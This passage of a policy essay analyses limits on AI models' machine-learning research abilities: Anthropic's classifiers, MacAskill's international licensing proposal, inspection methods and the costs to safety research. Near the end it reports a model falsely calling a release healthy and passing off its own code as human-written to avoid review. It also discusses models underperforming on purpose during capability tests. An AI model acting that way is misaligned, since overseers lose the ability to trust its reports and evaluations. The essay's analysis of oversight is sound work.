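The secrecy angered people who disagree about much else. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and called the policy "anti-science", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopoly. Anthropic disclosed the restriction on page 13 of the system card but left it out of the launch announcement, which described the other new safeguards at length. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reports that the model's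 documentation did not disclose it.

This objection applies to withholding too, perhaps more strongly. A classifier flags particular requests, so the developer can tell the user about each one. A filtered model answers as well as it can, and some of the answers from Rathi and Radford's filtered models were fluent but false. If the developer published a list of the subjects it had removed, users would know which subjects to be careful with, but they still couldn't tell which answers the filtering had made worse.

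Critics also doubted that anyone could separate frontier development from ordinary product work. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* acknowledges that Anthropic's stated target was narrower than AI research in general. But a shop that trains a small model to search its catalogue also needs a data pipeline, and may train the model on several GPUs. A classifier has to guess the purpose from the request. Ready, the developer whose blog post drew attention to the passage, took it to mean that Anthropic could sabotage competitors' apps. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that researchers using AI against cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

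A broader restriction could remove abilities that are useful in biology, as one of Anthropic's own examples shows. In its launch announcement, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 working for over a week, with only high-level human guidance, on genetic data from millions of cells in 138 animal species. Mythos 5 designed and trained a machine learning model to find cells that do the same job in distantly related animals, and that model outperformed one recently published in *Science* that was 100 times as large. Anthropic's limit should allow this kind of work, but a developer that withheld every machine learning engineering task, or every tutorial on training models, might end up with a model that can't do it.

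The limit also benefits Anthropic commercially. The company's terms of service already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the classifiers help enforce that rule. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* suggests that Anthropic was mainly worried about rivals, especially in China. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the motive may be partly competitive but considers it legitimate anyway. He thinks the serious mistake was hiding the limit, a mistake Anthropic fixed within 48 hours.

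Anthropic's stated reason is the danger of "accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems" that are as risky as its own and may be less well protected. It says it is unsure how severe this danger is. Outsiders can't easily test this explanation, because a company that only wanted to hold back its rivals could impose the same limit. The best evidence of a safety motive would be a comparable limit on the company's own research. Howard's objection that Anthropic kept full use of its best model for itself is therefore the strongest criticism. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted in November answers a small part of this objection.

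### A rule for every developer

A rule that applied to all developers would avoid the charge of favouritism. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, proposes one in *International AI projects and differential AI development* (26 January 2026), which also appears in Forethought's newsletter under the slightly different title mentioned earlier. He describes it as work in progress from a line of research he doesn't plan to continue, so it is best read as a sketch.

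MacAskill considers AI research the most worrying ability an AI system could have. Once AI can do all of it, he expects progress to become so fast that systems that are easy to control would soon give way to systems that might not be. He also expects a small lead over rivals to become a decisive one. He proposes an international AI project with a monopoly only on training runs that use more than a set amount of computation and aim at AI that can meaningfully automate machine learning research, machine learning engineering or chip design, or that can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Other proposals for an international project would usually give it control of all frontier development.

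MacAskill offers two versions. Under the licensing version, a company needs permission for any training run above the threshold. The company gets permission if the international project trusts it, and if it accepts oversight and agrees not to try to meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. Under the prohibition version, the company needs no permission, but it breaks the law if a model trained above the threshold does meaningfully improve that automation. MacAskill calls the first version more restrictive and the second riskier. They differ mainly in timing, since the project can stop an unlicensed run before it starts, but by the time a prohibition takes effect the model may already exist.

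Such runs are so expensive that only a handful of companies would be affected, which MacAskill thinks makes close supervision practical. The project could audit a model's abilities at regular intervals during training or place its own supervisors inside the company. Penalties could include prison or a ban on training further models. He doesn't think the law needs an exact list of prohibited abilities, and points out that fraud law works without a complete definition of fraud.

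A reader of the newsletter replied that it would be difficult to define clearly which AI can meaningfully do AI research. The comparison with fraud doesn't fully answer this, because someone who commits fraud usually knows they are deceiving somebody, while a company could break MacAskill's rule unknowingly, just by building a better programming assistant. Research scores have tended to rise with general ability, so a strict reading of the rule might outlaw most improved models. If withholding worked, it would make the rule clearer. A company could show that it had filtered its data and left out the tasks, and an inspector could judge it on those steps as well as on the result.

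MacAskill acknowledges two risks. The rule might fail to cover every dangerous ability, and third parties might add a prohibited ability to a permitted model, for example by fine-tuning it. The second risk is serious because restoring a filtered subject to Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model took at most about 0.4% of the model's pretraining compute. If the threshold were $10^{26}$ operations and a company trained a filtered model with exactly that amount, somebody could restore the missing subject at the same share with $4 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or 1/250 of the threshold. To cover that run, the rule would have to count the computation behind the original model as part of it. Even then, an inspector would have to find a run small enough to hide in an ordinary data centre.

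### What an inspector could check

An inspector could examine the training data, the list of training tasks and the model's test results. The public currently learns little about the first two. Anthropic says in its system card that it used public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It says it cleaned and filtered this data using methods that included deduplication and classification. An inspector would need the classifier, its threshold, and random samples of both the kept and the removed text.

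Samples would be enough to check whether the filter works roughly as claimed. In the invented corpus of 10 trillion tokens, machine learning text made up about 0.025% of what remained after a filter that caught 95% of it, and about 0.095% after one that caught 81%. If all documents are the same length, the expected number of machine learning documents in a random sample of $n$ is

$$E = nq$$

where $q$ is their share of the corpus. In a sample of 100,000, the inspector would expect about 25 with the better filter and 95 with the worse one, which is an easy difference to see.

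Deliberate cheating would be much harder to find. Suppose the company puts 300 million tokens of machine learning papers back into the corpus, about as much text as *Deep Ignorance* used to restore part of its models' biology knowledge. The expected count rises from 25 to 28, but chance alone typically moves it by about five in either direction, so the added papers would be hard to distinguish from those an honest filter misses. Text written by other models could cause a similar problem, because an unfiltered model could explain the same ideas in what looks like material on statistics or numerical programming. The inspector would also have to confirm that the records describe the model in question, for example by repeating a short stretch of training from a saved copy and checking whether it gives the same weights.

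Lists of training tasks are shorter than lists of documents, and an inspector could read the program behind each task. The inspector could look for machine learning libraries and check whether the environments themselves had access to GPUs, which ordinary software tests don't need. These checks would reveal practice on tasks that resemble frontier research, which take an enormous amount of GPU time, but might miss practice on small artificial tasks, which take very little. A list also wouldn't show what the model learned from ordinary software tasks, and an inspector who looked only at reinforcement learning would miss any fine-tuning on transcripts of the staff's own research.

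Test results are the most direct evidence because the rule is about what the model can do, however it learned to do it. But a model can score low even if it has the ability. The company might run it in poor software, which was enough to make GPT-5.1 Codex Max look incapable of research, or classifiers might stop it from doing the work. The inspector would therefore need something like Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards off, and the freedom to choose the software.

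A model might also underperform on purpose. In biology tests of a version trained without its usual safeguards, Anthropic observed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the tasks, but it doubts that this changed its conclusions. An inspector relying on a low score would need to rule out deliberate underperformance, for example by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the test tasks to see whether the score jumped. A jump would still be ambiguous, since fine-tuning can teach a model something new as well as draw out what it already knows.

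Inspectors would do best to compare the data records, the task list and the model's research scores. If a model scored well on research despite clean data records and an approved task list, that would suggest either that the records were false or that withholding doesn't work. Either finding would be useful, but an inspector could not easily tell which was correct. None of these checks covers training after the inspection, so the rule would also require monitoring of later training runs.

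### Whether developers would agree

Developers have much more to lose by withholding the ability from themselves than from customers. Anthropic expected the first version of its customer limits to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. But OpenAI and Anthropic both report progress in automating their own research, and using a model without the ability would hinder that work.

In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. It cited failings such as reporting that a software release was healthy without checking properly, and trying to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. Anthropic also said it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, one of the signs it watches for. METR's later estimate of 1.9 times is close to a doubling, although Anthropic and METR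 may not measure progress in the same way.

If AI caused all of that acceleration, a company that alone stopped using it for research would need roughly 23 months to make the progress that an otherwise equal rival that kept using it made in 12. No company is likely to accept that voluntarily for long. A rule that held back every developer equally would remove most of the disadvantage, which is a good argument for MacAskill's approach over voluntary restraint.

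MacAskill goes further and argues that companies would have only a weak incentive to cheat, because they would risk detection, whistleblowers and severe penalties, and could still earn large profits from permitted models. But he wants the rule because a small lead in automated research could become a decisive advantage. If so, a company that secretly kept the ability while its rivals gave it up could gain enormously, and would gain more the better they complied. Governments might also protect a national company that cheated. The penalties might deter a company that expected to be caught, so the argument depends heavily on inspections, which could miss a good deal on the evidence above.

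He offers countries outside the project access to many advanced abilities, which would give them less reason to build their own AI industries. This offer may matter more than the penalties. Governments would use grants, prizes and advance purchases to encourage AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, negotiation and teaching. A company that kept AI research out of its models' training could sell such systems, provided that the models' general reasoning stayed intact.

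### The cost to safety research

AI safety research uses many of the same skills as research on making AI systems more capable. Safety researchers train small models to study how unwanted behaviour arises, examine activations and build automatic tests. Anthropic says its staff used Mythos 5 to investigate a new way of steering a model, translate prompts for safety tests, and make a test system for AI agents more robust. A model without machine learning knowledge would probably do these jobs worse. Fortune (2026) reports that some users found Fable 5 less useful for AI model development because its guardrails were too strict, which suggests that blocking requests makes a model less useful even when it keeps the ability.

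Whether this cost defeats the purpose depends on which kind of research slows down more. Suppose that reaching some dangerous level of ability takes $K$ units of capability research, that developers do $c$ units a year, and that safety researchers do $s$ units of their own work a year. The amount of safety work finished by then is

$$W = \frac{sK}{c}$$

If withholding halves both $s$ and $c$, the world takes twice as long to reach the dangerous level, but $W$ stays the same. If it halves $s$ and reduces $c$ by only a quarter, $W$ falls by a third, and the world reaches the dangerous level with less safety work done. Withholding increases $W$ only if it slows capability research by a larger fraction than safety research.

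Slowing AI development and safety research equally could still be worthwhile, because some safeguards depend more on time than on research output. Legislatures need time to pass laws, inspectors to learn their work, and people to respond to each new model. But withholding the ability could also slow safety research more than development, because large developers have many skilled engineers who could carry on without the model's help, while a small academic safety group might depend on it almost entirely.

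A developer can handle this problem more easily by blocking than by withholding, because it can exempt people it trusts from a block. iXBT describes verification programmes that give approved cybersecurity and life science organisations fewer restrictions. A similar programme for AI safety researchers would need a test of what counts as safety work, and it would let the developer decide which outside researchers could study its technology with its best model. A developer that trained the knowledge into a removable module could also give approved researchers the complete model. A developer that filters data or leaves out tasks can't exempt anyone unless it trains the ability back in.
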